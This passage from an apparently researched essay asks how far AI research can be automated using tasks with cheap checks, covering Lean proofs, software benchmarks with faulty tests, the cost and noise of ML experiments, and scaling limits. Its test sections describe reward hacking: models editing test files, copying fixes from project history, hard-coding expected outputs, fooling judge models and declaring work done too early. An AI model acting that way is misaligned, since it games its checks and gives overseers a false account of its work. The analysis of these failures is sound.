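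Lean can't check whether a formal statement matches what the mathematician meant. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. If the person translating it into Lean forgets the word "positive", the statement becomes false, since 0³ + 1³ = 1³, and a model could disprove it in a line or two without refuting the actual theorem.

A bad translation can also make a hard theorem trivial. Euclid proved that for every number there is a larger prime. If this is mistranslated as "there is a number with a larger prime", then 2 and 3 are enough to prove it, and Lean will accept the proof. Lean's conventions, such as treating division by zero as zero, can cause other mistranslations. If a model writes both the statements and the proofs, and is rewarded for each theorem it proves, training will tend to favour translations that make the theorems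 easier. Developers can prevent this by setting the statements beforehand, but someone then has to check the translations.

Passing Lean's check also doesn't show that a theorem matters. A computer could prove endless facts like 17 + 25 = 42, and all of them would pass. A developer could ask for theorems that the model only sometimes manages to prove, but many hard statements are of no interest to anyone, so this could lead to the same problem as the bug injector that multiplies ever longer numbers.

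In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model and announced them in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many had Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors. A mathematician can concentrate on the formal statement and its definitions if a manuscript has a complete Lean proof, but otherwise has to follow the whole argument. If following the argument took a week per manuscript, a hundred manuscripts would take one mathematician about two years.

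A developer can add the formally proved results to the next model's training data fairly safely once someone has checked the statements. Adding the others is much riskier, because a filter would need to catch convincing proofs with subtle errors. The release doesn't show how much of the model's ability came from self-generated data, and strong results are consistent with many ways of training a model.

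### Why models do so well on long tasks that are cheap to check

The experiments so far mostly use small tasks. But in April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argued in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* that models could often complete enormous software engineering (SWE) projects as long as the results were easy to check.

A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Greenblatt's central estimate is that the horizon on software tasks that are easy to check and need no new ideas is about 20 times as long as on METR's standard set of tasks. A model with a 10-hour horizon on METR's tasks, for example, would have a horizon of about 200 hours, or five working weeks, on these. Greenblatt had previously expected a factor of about 4, and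 now finds a factor well above 100 plausible.

The estimate rests partly on Greenblatt's own trials, which included two software projects that would each take people 3 to 30 years of work. With an hour or two of human guidance at the start and some later reminders, the models did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on these projects. The code quality was low, and one result was mostly worse than the best open-source alternative. The models did much less well on an AI research task that was also easy to check but already had a well-optimised solution. Their progress on it was worth between a few days and a bit over a week of work. This is informal evidence from one researcher who chose the tasks and judged the results, so the factor of 20 is best treated as a rough guess. The horizon is also far shorter for high reliability, such as success nine times in ten.

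Greenblatt gives two explanations for the gap. AI companies can train models directly on tasks that are easy to check, and a model can check its own work while doing such a task. It can write a test suite, make a change, see what fails and try again. A bad decision then rarely ruins the result, since the tests will often expose it, and the model can keep improving the program for as long as the developer is willing to pay.

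Greenblatt thinks the second effect is larger. Some tasks are easy for a developer to grade in training but hard for the model to check while it works, for instance because only the developer has the answer key. According to Greenblatt, models do only somewhat better on these tasks than on tasks that are hard for anyone to check, and far worse than on tasks they can check themselves. If that is right, much of the factor of 20 comes from checking during the work, so it is weaker evidence for self-generated training data than it first appears.

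The engineer Marc Brooker (2026) expects websites to be one of the harder problems for models in the long run, even though a model can produce a passable one in a single attempt. A website has to be easy for people to use, and people give slow and inconsistent feedback.

Another explanation for the gap, from the online discussion of Greenblatt's post, is that tasks that are easy to check also tend to be easy to split up. Suppose the job is to rebuild an existing program that comes with a full set of tests. A manager could give it to a large team of people who each know little about the whole. Each person would pick one failing test, look at how the original program behaves, write the missing piece and confirm that nothing else broke. The result would probably be messy, with many mistakes in the parts the tests didn't cover, which is roughly what the models produce. On this account, a task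 that would take one person a year may be a few hundred tasks of a day or a week each, and the model's true horizon is closer to a week than a year.

Greenblatt broadly agreed but thought this point changed the practical conclusion less than one might expect. A model that can do a week's work at a time and hand it on to other copies of itself might still speed up AI research a lot. The two views differ about tasks that are hard to delegate. If the gap exists mostly because some tasks are easy to split up, better training won't produce comparable results on work where someone has to keep the whole problem in mind, which includes a good deal of research.

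### When the tests are wrong

All of this assumes that passing the tests means doing the job. METR's *Research Update* (2025) examined that assumption on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. Each task had taken the projects' maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours, and the average was 1.3 hours. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, attempted the tasks without seeing the maintainers' tests. Its code passed all of the tests 38% of the time (plus or minus 19 percentage points).

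METR then reviewed 15 of the attempts by hand, and none was ready for the maintainers to accept. Four had passed every test, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and three broke the project's formatting or typing rules. One of the four didn't get the core functionality right. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to make each of the four acceptable, about a third of the time the average task had originally taken.

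Four attempts is a tiny sample, current models are far more capable than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and both projects have unusually high standards. The study is therefore a poor guide to how often today's models produce unusable code, but it illustrates well how much a conventional test suite does not check. METR adds that the agent made some progress on documentation and similar goals, so these skills may be improving as fast as the ones that tests measure while remaining behind them.

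Tests can also reject correct work, and in SWE-bench Verified they often did. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks had tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI had concentrated on tasks that models often failed, so this rate doesn't apply to the rest, but the flawed tasks it found make up at least 16% of the whole benchmark. According to The Decoder, some tests required specific implementation details, and others checked functions that the task description never mentioned.

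OpenAI recommended that developers use SWE-Bench Pro instead, but withdrew that advice later in the year. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken too. An independent audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%. Some of these tasks have tests that require the exact class names the maintainers chose, which a model can only guess or remember.

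The best scores on SWE-Bench Pro had meanwhile risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task would score only 70%, so at least ten points of the top score must have come from broken tasks. Two likely sources of those points are memorized fixes and copied solutions. According to The Decoder, OpenAI found that several leading models could reproduce some of SWE-bench Verified's original fixes. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories.

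Hyrax (2026), a software vendor's blog, relays a test by the coding company Cursor in which Claude Opus 4.8 retrieved the fix from the project's history or the web in 63% of its successful attempts at SWE-Bench Pro. When Cursor blocked both routes, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. If the model had needed the fix every time it retrieved one, the score would have fallen to about 32%. Evidently it could solve most of those tasks without looking up the fix, and looked it up because that was easier.

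Self-play SWE-RL tested both versions of its model on the same flawed benchmarks, so these faults probably affect the comparison between the versions less than they affect either score. The more serious problem is that developers also train models with tests of the same kind.

### What a model learns from a faulty test

The damage a faulty test does depends on what it rewards. If a test suite ignores documentation, training does not reward a model for writing it or for writing it better. The result would look a lot like the code that METR reviewed. Besiroglu, Barnett and Erdil (2025) argue in *Sweatshop data is over* that coding tools struggle to build complex, maintainable software because they were rewarded mainly for satisfying simple test cases.

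A test that is too strict does a different kind of harm, because it rejects correct solutions. Suppose a model writes eight solutions, seven of them correct, and the test accepts only the one that happens to use the maintainers' class name. Training then pushes the model away from six correct solutions and towards a lucky guess. On a few scattered tasks this mostly adds noise, but on many tasks from well-known projects it rewards the model for remembering those projects.

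Reward hacking is the most dangerous result. In coding, a model may learn to edit the test files, find the answer online, or write code that recognises the test inputs and prints the expected outputs. These habits may persist in tasks that aren't tested. Greenblatt often saw models skip large parts of a job or declare it finished too early, and suspects that poor incentives in training explain some of what looks like stupidity.

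Developers can easily repair many of these faults. The self-play system restores the original test files before grading and deletes the project's history before the solver starts, which blocks two of the easiest ways to cheat. Hiding the tests makes it very hard to write code that merely recognises them. Ordinary tools can enforce formatting rules and measure how much of a program its tests cover. But each repair blocks a shortcut that somebody has already thought of, and some of the new checks have weaknesses too. For example, a model can score well on coverage with tests that run every line without checking the results.

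Tests are poorly suited to measuring qualities such as clear documentation and readable code, which a reader has to judge. METR suggests that a lot depends on how well language models can judge these qualities. If they can give useful rewards for messier goals, the gap between passing the tests and finishing the job could close quickly. Such judges have had mixed results so far, because models have learned to fool them during training.

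Overly strict tests also take a lot of work to fix, because someone has to compare every task description with its tests and decide whether a competent programmer could have known what the tests checked for. People had already screened SWE-bench Verified once for such problems. It became a standard measure of progress after its release in August 2024, and OpenAI abandoned it 18 months later.

### Who builds the environments?

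Most people who design environments for a living think better ones need expert designers. Peter McIntyre, whose company has trouble finding enough specialists, told Transformer that "if you try to do it too quickly, you'll just produce slop." Recordings of experts at their usual work are not an easy substitute, because they are likely to be too unstructured for current training methods.

Besiroglu and colleagues, whose company Mechanize builds environments, take a similar view. To train a model as an infrastructure engineer, an environment has to test whether the model's systems survive failures, stay secure and cope with growing demand, which takes far more than checking that they run once under controlled conditions. They think building such an environment requires full-time specialists who spend months on a set of tasks. Besiroglu and colleagues, like McIntyre, have a commercial interest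 in the claim that expert-built environments are scarce and valuable. Still, AI companies seem to agree to some extent, since Transformer reports that spending on outside data has risen to billions of dollars a year.

The case for automation is that Envs-FORGE produced 100 working environments using fewer than three million tokens, and that models will get better at this. Even if experts are still needed, each might be able to produce many more environments by writing a few good examples for a model to vary and extend. Davidson expects money to solve the problem, telling Transformer that "the market economy will find a way." Greenblatt is less sure, because it's hard to check whether an environment is good, and it's unclear how much harm it does if a sizeable share are badly flawed.

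Part of the disagreement may arise because people have different tasks in mind. Automated generation works well when it can start from something correct, such as a repository whose tests pass or a terminal task with a known solution. McIntyre's prompt-injection environments have no such starting point, because no model is fully resistant. It is easy to check whether a particular attack worked, so a model could generate attacks and keep the successful ones. But an environment made from those attacks would not cover attacks that neither the model nor its developers had thought of, which the specialists are needed to find.

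## Are machine-learning experiments cheap to check?

The result of a machine-learning experiment is often a number that nobody disputes. A researcher might think that a new learning-rate schedule, which sets how strongly training adjusts the weights at each step, will produce a better language model. To test this, the researcher trains one model with each schedule and compares how well they predict text that neither has seen. Comparing the two scores takes a moment, but both models must be trained first. The check can therefore be objective and still cost far more than writing the few lines of code it tests.

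### What a correct example costs

Let g be the cost of generating an attempt, c the cost of checking it, and p the share of attempts that succeed. A developer needs 1/p attempts on average to get one success, so with a perfect verifier each correct example costs:

(g + c) / p

This example uses made-up numbers. A coding attempt costs $0.50 to generate and $0.01 to check, and 20% of attempts succeed, so each correct example costs $0.51 / 0.2, or $2.55. A machine-learning experiment costs $2 to design and code, plus $24 to run (12 hours on a chip that rents for $2 an hour), and 5% of the ideas work. Each correct example therefore costs $26 / 0.05, or $520, about 200 times as much. Of that $520, $480 pays for training runs, and 19 out of 20 of those runs test ideas that fail.

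This experiment isn't cheap to check by the definition in the third premise, because the check costs 12 times as much as the attempt. The data could still be affordable, since ten thousand such examples would cost $5.2 million, a small sum for companies that together spend billions of dollars a year on outside data. But if each check were a $24,000 training run, a single example would cost about $480,000.

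Reinforcement learning needs many graded attempts for each update, so even modest experiments can take a lot of computation to check. *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) trains a small model on tasks from Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. Each training step grades 128 scripts, and running them all at once would take 256 processors and 2,048 GB of memory. Each script can run for up to ten minutes. The limit is twenty minutes on four tasks with larger datasets, because ten would have ruled out almost every honest attempt.

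### Shrinking the experiment

One way to reduce the computing time is to train agents on tiny experiments. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried this at Meta AI in *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents*. They started with 60 Kaggle competitions, in which a model writes code to train a predictor and a grader scores the predictions against hidden answers. The datasets averaged about 4 million samples, and a script took 196 seconds to run on average. GRPO with four attempts per task and up to 20 turns per attempt could therefore need 80 executions, or more than four hours of computing, for a single task.

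Most of that time depends on the size of the dataset. Cutting the real datasets down would have broken their test sets and made the human competitors' scores useless for comparison, so Zhou and colleagues had language models build new, small tasks from scratch. Their system, SandMLE, works in four steps:

1. A model extracts the structure of an existing competition, moves it to another subject, adds a difficulty such as blurred images, and invents a hidden rule that determines the right answers.
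2. A second model writes code that generates 50 to 200 samples according to the rule. The code also trains some simple methods on the samples, and their scores set the thresholds for bronze, silver and gold medals.
3. A third model writes the grader.
4. A fourth writes the task description and leaves out the answers.

One of the original competitions was to identify the species of animals in photographs. SandMLE turned it into the task of classifying road damage in 147 artificial images, blurred as if taken from a moving car. The correct label depends on properties that a program can measure, such as contrast, so nobody has to label the images by hand.

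SandMLE started with 1,200 task ideas and discarded those whose code kept failing or whose medal thresholds were in the wrong order. This left 912 tasks, of which 848 went into training. Execution became more than 13 times faster, averaging 14 seconds, so 80 executions took about 19 minutes. The model earned part of its reward for submitting valid predictions and more for each medal threshold it passed. When the researchers instead rewarded only correct formatting and gold-medal scores, the largest model won half as many medals in the later tests.

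Those tests used MLE-bench-lite, a set of 22 full-size Kaggle competitions that were not among the original 60. The researchers compared three versions of each model: the original, one trained to imitate Claude Sonnet 4.5's work on those 60, and one trained with SandMLE. They also varied the scaffold, the software that lets a model run code and see the results. SandMLE training used only the ReAct scaffold.

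| Model size (parameters) | Scaffold | Medals: original | Medals: imitation | Medals: SandMLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | ReAct | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 14 billion | ReAct | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| 30 billion | ReAct | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| 14 billion | AIDE | 6 | 4 | 7 |
| 14 billion | AIRA | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 30 billion | AIDE | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 30 billion | AIRA | 4 | 3 | 6 |

Zhou and colleagues report relative improvements of 20.3% to 66.9% over imitation in the ReAct results. This amounts to one or two more medals out of 22, and a single lucky run could produce that difference. The full table is more convincing, because SandMLE beat the original model in six of the seven comparisons and tied in the other.

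On 62 further full-size tasks from another collection, MLE-Dojo, the 30-billion-parameter model's score against human competitors rose from 29.1 to 38.6 with one scaffold, while the 14-billion-parameter model's score with AIDE rose only from 37.7 to 37.9. Some of the skill transfers from tiny tasks to full-size ones, but how much depends on the model and the scaffold. Training on tiny tasks also gives a model no reason to learn when to abandon an overnight run, because its results always arrive in 14 seconds.

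### Paying for full-size experiments

Later work suggests that real checks are practical, at least for experiments the size of a Kaggle competition. In *MLExpert*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model on full-size competitions. One attempt can contain many experiments, so a single reward at the end wastes most of the information. They instead give a reward whenever an experiment finishes and apply it to every decision the model has made since the previous result. Training can then continue while slower experiments are still running.

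The share of MLE-bench-lite competitions in which the model won a medal rose from 37.9% to 72.7%, with most of the increase coming before reinforcement learning. Imitating records of coding and tool use raised the rate to 47.0%, and imitating larger models' work on machine-learning and scientific tasks raised it to 62.1%. Reinforcement learning on the model's own checked attempts added the last 10.6 points. Ordinary GRPO, which gives one reward for the whole attempt, instead lowered the rate from 62.1% to 56.1%, so a method that works well for short answers can make a model worse when attempts are long and slow to check.

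*Frontis-MA1* (2026) started from the same base model and used imitation and reinforcement learning to teach it separate skills, such as drafting, debugging and combining solutions. The model's medal rate rose from 39.4% to 60.6%. Neither result depended on shrinking the data to a couple of hundred samples, so the resources needed for checking look like less of an obstacle than they did in the SandMLE paper. But a Kaggle competition is still a far smaller job than training a frontier language model.

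### Generating the research tasks

Developers also need enough experiments to train models on. In *ML-AutoResearch*, Cai, Saeidi and Behl (2026) built a pipeline that creates them without human help. GPT-5 proposes a research topic, describes a task and suggests a dataset, and the pipeline searches Hugging Face, a site that hosts public datasets, for the closest match. GPT-5 then writes starter code that does the task in a basic way and a script that scores attempts to improve on it.

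Much of this code doesn't work at first, so GPT-5 tries out each task. If the attempt crashes or produces no usable score, the pipeline randomly chooses whether to have GPT-5 repair the code using the error messages or rewrite it from scratch. Always repairing tends to preserve a bad design, while always restarting throws away useful work. Of 1,000 topics, 914 had a suitable dataset or didn't need one, and 555 became working environments. This check confirms that a task runs and returns a score, but not that the score measures anything a researcher would care about.

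GPT-5 then attempted each task up to 256 times, which produced about 34,000 trajectories. Filtering cut these to about 17,000, and the filter that worked best kept only attempts that beat the starter code. GPT-5 never beat the starter code on 195 of the 555 tasks, so under that filter the hardest third of the tasks contributed no training data.

Smaller Qwen models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters learned to imitate the remaining trajectories. Their average scores on MLGym, a benchmark of machine-learning research tasks, rose by 5.7%, 9.1% and 5.9%. On a second benchmark, MLAgentBench, the 14-billion-parameter model's score rose from 0.126 to 0.420. The trained models also improved the training script of a small language model, beating the baseline by 5%. These gains are useful, but they are little evidence that a model could improve itself this way, because the small models were copying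 a much stronger one.

To see whether the method depended on GPT-5's demonstrations, the researchers replaced them with trajectories from Qwen3-32B. The 8-billion-parameter model's average MLGym score still rose, by 3.0%. But that average covers only three seeds (the numbers that start the random choices in a run). The score rose by 0.17 on one, fell by 0.08 on another and hardly changed on the third, so the 3.0% gain could easily be luck.

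### How many runs does a result need?

Two training runs with identical code can give different results, because the model's initial weights and the order of its training data are random. *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024) proposes counting one training method as better than another only if the gain is larger than the variation between runs of the same method.

The number of runs needed for each method, or each arm of the comparison, is roughly:

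n = 2(z₁ + z₂)²σ² / Δ²

Here Δ is the true difference between the methods, and σ is the standard deviation between runs of the same method. For a two-sided test at 5% significance, z₁ is 1.96, and two equally good methods will appear to differ 5% of the time. For 80% power, z₂ is 0.84, and the test will detect a real difference of size Δ 80% of the time.

If a new method raises a benchmark score by 0.3 points and the standard deviation σ is 0.5, detecting the gain takes n = 2 × 2.8² × 0.5² / 0.3², or about 44 runs per arm. Halving the gain would quadruple the number of runs. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, applies the same formula with a standard deviation of 5 points. Detecting a 2-point gain, the size of many published results, then takes about 99 runs per arm.

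In the earlier cost example, 44 runs at $24 each come to $1,056, even if the developer already has the runs for the old method. Each correct example would then cost ($2 + $1,056) / 0.05, or about $21,000. The data would still contain mistakes. If 5% of ideas bring the full 0.3-point gain and the rest do nothing, only about 63% of the accepted ideas are real improvements, because the test accepts 80% of the good ideas and 2.5% of the useless ones.

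Few researchers run close to this many repeats. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) notes that comparisons of pre-training methods for models with 1 to 8 billion parameters rarely repeat a run with a different seed. Its own main comparisons mostly use three seeds. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) used single runs because of the expense.

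Single runs are more defensible in pre-training, because some measurements there have very little noise. The metadata study repeated the last tenth of one training run with three different sets of data. The average score across ten benchmarks had a standard deviation of only 0.1 points, although scores on individual benchmarks differed by more than a point. Repeating the whole run would probably have produced more variation. With a standard deviation of 0.1, two runs per arm would be enough to detect a 0.3-point gain. *Staged Factorial Screening for Budget-Constrained Micro-Pretraining* (2026) trained small models for two to ten minutes and found that the random seed accounted for less than 0.5% of the variation in how well they predicted text.

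Fine-tuning can be much noisier than pre-training. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated a fine-tuning recipe with different seeds and found that the variation between runs was about twice the benchmark's sampling error, the uncertainty from using a limited number of questions. Detecting a large improvement in pre-training might therefore take only one or two runs, while detecting a small improvement in a model's reasoning after fine-tuning might take dozens.

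A developer who only wants training data can tolerate more noise than one deciding what to put into the next model. Random errors in the reward mostly slow learning, so a model may learn more from many experiments with one run each than from a few with 44 runs each. But the model could also learn to exploit the noise. If it tries 50 useless changes and reports the best score, and σ is 0.5, it will on average appear to have found a gain of about 1.1 points. Rerunning the best-scoring change with new seeds would expose the false gain and take far less compute than repeating all 50 experiments.

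### When a small test misleads

Repeating a small experiment reduces the noise but doesn't show whether the result would hold in a much larger one, because some methods help more as training grows and others help only in small models. A mild version of this problem appeared even in the ten-minute experiments, where the best settings depended on how long training lasted. This dependence accounted for about 11% of the variation in results, far more than the seed did.

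Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, discusses a more dramatic example. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) measured how much more computation an LSTM, an older kind of neural network, needed to match the performance of a modern Transformer, the design behind today's language models. The LSTM needed 6.3 times as much at 10¹⁵ FLOP (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation) and 26 times as much at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

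Between these two points, the Transformer's advantage grows roughly as the 0.42 power of computation. If the same trend held for smaller experiments, the advantage would disappear at around 10¹³ FLOP. A researcher limited to tests of that size would have had no reason to switch to the Transformer, which now dominates the field. Epoch AI says that a naive extrapolation to 10²³ FLOP gives an advantage of more than 20,000 times.

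That last figure deserves little confidence because it extends the trend across at least five orders of magnitude. The study's largest experiments used about 10¹⁸ FLOP, and those with LSTMs used less than 10¹⁷. Epoch AI warns that the trend may itself change with scale. The direct evidence for scale dependence is good only within the range of the experiments, though experience at AI companies also suggests that scale matters. Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale."

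Small tests can make an idea look better or worse than it would at full scale. Epoch AI suggests that training models to reason, or to respond to human feedback, would plausibly have been a waste of time with a model as weak as GPT-2, though both later became very important. If a developer rewards a model only for improvements in tiny experiments, training will favour tricks that work in tiny models and will not reward ideas that need a large one.

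### Predicting large runs from small ones

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson think researchers can get around much of this problem. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), they point out that a language model's performance often follows a clear trend as training grows. Before training GPT-4, OpenAI accurately predicted some of its properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computation. AI researchers might likewise use small experiments to predict the results of large ones, perhaps without running the large ones.

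A developer can test some ideas without a full-size run by training the old and new methods at several small sizes and comparing the trends as well as the scores. A new method that does worse at the smallest size but improves faster as size increases may be worth keeping. If the three small runs for each method use 1/1,000, 1/300 and 1/100 of the computation of a full run, they use less than 1.5% of it in total.

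GPT-4 is a fairly favourable case for extrapolation, however, because OpenAI was predicting how a planned model would perform. A researcher with a new method has to predict whether it will beat the old one, and small errors in the trend grow quickly. If a method's advantage grows as a power of computation, an error of 0.1 in the exponent makes the predicted advantage wrong by a factor of 2 when extrapolated over three orders of magnitude of computation, and by a factor of about 3 over five. If a method has no effect in small models, researchers cannot extrapolate from them to predict its effect in large ones.

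The field has already made an expensive mistake of this kind. In 2020, researchers led by Jared Kaplan used relatively small training runs to estimate how to divide computation between making a model larger and training it on more data. DeepMind later found a substantially better balance in its work on a model called Chinchilla. According to Epoch AI, correcting the balance and switching to Transformers together produced most of the measured efficiency gains between LSTMs and modern Transformers.

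Eth and Davidson also reply that more efficient training would let the same chips run more experiments. They add that AI researchers could find bugs before a run starts, stop a run once its result is clear, and learn more from each run. They accept that relying on such workarounds could still slow progress.

They also expect research to shift towards improvements that don't require large training runs, such as better prompts and scaffolds. Du and colleagues tested something close to this by having their trained model improve a scaffold for GPT-4.1-nano, a small model. Its weights stayed fixed, so each check only required running it on competition mathematics problems. On problems from other years, GPT-4.1-nano solved 43.7% with the new scaffold and 20.0% with the original. The new scaffold also called the model more than eight times per problem instead of once, so part of the gain came from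 using more computation on each answer. Taking the most common of five answers, a much simpler way to use extra computation, reached only 24.8%.

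## How much of AI research has outcomes that can be checked cheaply?

AI researchers choose questions, design tests, write and speed up code, run experiments, interpret results and build data for the next model. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists more than sixty such tasks in six groups: deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Epoch AI rates each task from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does the task with little or no human involvement).

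Those ratings are subjective estimates of how much of the work AI does, not how easy the work is to check. A model might write most of the analysis of an experiment even when there is no quick way to test whether the conclusion is right. The table below sorts the work roughly by how hard it is to check.

| Task | Is there a cheap check? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing questions | No | Good researchers disagree, and the answer may take months to appear |
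| Designing experiments | Rarely | A result doesn't show whether another design would have been better |
| Implementing a precise design | Usually | A program can compare the new code with a slow version that works |
| Optimising code | Often, at small scale | Some faults appear only in full-size training runs |
| Running experiments | Partly | Crashes are obvious, but subtle bugs are not |
| Interpreting results | Rarely | Ruling out a fluke or a bug can take many more runs |
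| Building data and environments | Disputed | A program can confirm that an environment runs, but not that it teaches anything useful |

### Where the cheap checks are

In April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research considered how much of AI research consists of software tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need no new ideas. Greenblatt thinks models have long time horizons on these tasks, but concluded that "not that much" of current AI research straightforwardly fits this description. Most machine-learning research at AI companies needs either an expensive evaluation or a fair amount of taste to come up with the idea, set up the experiment or interpret the result.

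The clearest exception is implementing something that a researcher has already specified precisely. For example, if a team has a slow but correct implementation of a new architecture and wants a fast one for a different type of chip, a model can write the fast version and compare its outputs with those of the slow one on small inputs. Greenblatt thinks this could make complicated architectures, and mixtures of different chips, much more practical. Other examples are simple internal tools and experiments with prompts or scaffolds, as long as a good, cheap benchmark exists.

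By contrast, confirming that optimised code for a full-size training run is correct and efficient takes expensive experiments. Some optimisations also change what the model learns. For instance, a developer can keep more chips busy by synchronising them less, but this may make the trained model worse. Comparing the new outputs with the old ones can't show whether it is worse, because the outputs are expected to differ.

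Greenblatt leaves two kinds of work undecided, building RL environments and collecting and processing data. This complicates the argument about self-generated data, because models would have to take over both jobs to supply their own training. If people have to inspect every environment, the whole process will go only as fast as they can inspect, even if checking the attempts made inside each environment takes almost no effort.

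AI research also requires good ideas, even when the results are easy to check. In Greenblatt's trial on one such task, the models made at most a bit over a week's progress. They had trouble finding good ideas, choosing between them and deciding how long to spend on each. They mostly made small tweaks, and they wasted time waiting for runs to finish.

Greenblatt has also tried to automate small AI safety projects, and found that the system's poor judgement was the biggest obstacle. The system could often complete straightforward pieces of work that would take a person between a day and a few weeks. Greenblatt often compensated for its poor judgement by having it do the project much more thoroughly, which added a lot of low-value work.

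### What the remaining work does to overall speed

Suppose AI does a share s of the work k times faster and has no effect on the rest. The overall speed-up is:

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

If tasks that took 60% of a project's time before AI go 20 times faster, the project takes 0.4 + 0.6/20, or 0.43, of its original time, so it goes about 2.3 times faster. If those tasks took 90% of the time, the project goes about 6.9 times faster.

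This formula is known as Amdahl's law, and it shows how the work that AI doesn't speed up limits the overall gain. If AI speeds up 60% of the work, the overall speed-up can never exceed 2.5 times, however fast the AI gets. Making the AI 200 times faster at that work instead of 20 times faster raises the overall speed-up only from 2.3 to just under 2.5. Extending the 20-fold speed-up to another 10% of the work would raise the overall speed-up from 2.3 to 3.0.

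According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic says Claude writes so much code that human review has become the constraint, which the company described as a textbook case of Amdahl's law. Extra review also reduces the overall speed-up. In the 60% example, the speed-up falls from 2.3 to 1.9 if reviewing the AI's work adds 10% of the original time.

Fast coding can sometimes make up for slow decisions about what to code, but the formula leaves this out because it assumes that tasks can't substitute for one another. Suppose a team takes four weeks to choose the best of ten ideas, and six weeks to implement and test it. If AI makes the second stage 20 times faster, the project takes 4.3 weeks instead of ten. But the team could now skip the choosing and test all ten ideas in three weeks, which is about 3.3 times faster than the original ten weeks.

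Testing ten ideas instead of choosing carefully among them only works if the team already has ten worth testing and the tests are cheap and reliable. When each test is a $24,000 training run, choosing carefully looks attractive again.

Greenblatt makes the more general version of this reply with a deliberately extreme example, in which AI does easily checked tasks a trillion times faster and more cheaply than people but is no better than today at anything else. Greenblatt expects that AI research would then accelerate massively, probably by working very differently from today, for example by finding large improvements entirely through tiny experiments.

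For less extreme abilities, Greenblatt expects a moderate speed-up, after which companies would quickly run into another bottleneck. Even so, much current progress seems to come from fairly uninteresting research, so a very fast engineer with mediocre taste could be very useful. AI might work on large parts of such projects for the equivalent of months, with people supplying the ideas. Greenblatt thinks that, at the April 2026 rate of progress, AI is at least several years from getting more out of expensive experiments than the best human researchers do, because that would require taste as good as theirs.

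### Research without a score

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents perform without an automatic score to show whether they are succeeding. The study took the central questions of two papers that some of its own coauthors had helped write. Both had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and weren't yet public. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 tried to answer each question without seeing the paper. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the agent's work as if it were a conference submission.

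One question was about the personas language models adopt and how far developers can control them. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike what it was meant for. The agents had six days, $3,000 each for model use, and enough compute for hundreds of GPU hours of experiments.

The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, debugged rented machines that kept crashing, and ran hundreds of experiments and robustness checks. People fixed one bug in the scaffold, extended the deadline by a day and asked for a more readable draft, but did none of the engineering for the research itself. Eleven of the researchers' collaborators had answered a survey beforehand, and nine of them expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors.

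Both reviewers rejected the results, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. But the agents then tested those hypotheses on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and dropped them too soon. In the persona project, the agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. In the other project, the agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours and then argued that no such detector could exist. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy".

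The agents also failed to use the feedback they had. Their own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the complaints that the human experts later made. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims when they should have started again. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. The reviewer's record is therefore weak evidence that AI can already judge research better than it can do it.

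Two papers is a very small sample. The reviewers were coauthors of the study, knew an AI had written the work, and had already answered the questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. The original authors had worked on their papers for far longer than six days, but a lack of resources is a weak explanation for the failure, since both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent.

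A poor scaffold is another possible explanation. To test this, the researchers repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. This agent clearly improved on the first by using a real dataset in which the data had shifted, but its experiments were also too small and contributed nothing new. It used its entire budget in just over two days. The researchers couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model because Anthropic had deliberately limited its ability to do frontier AI research.

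Even if the result holds for stronger models, its importance is unclear. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much frontier AI development depends on open-ended research rather than on steadily improving well-defined scores.

### Research with a score

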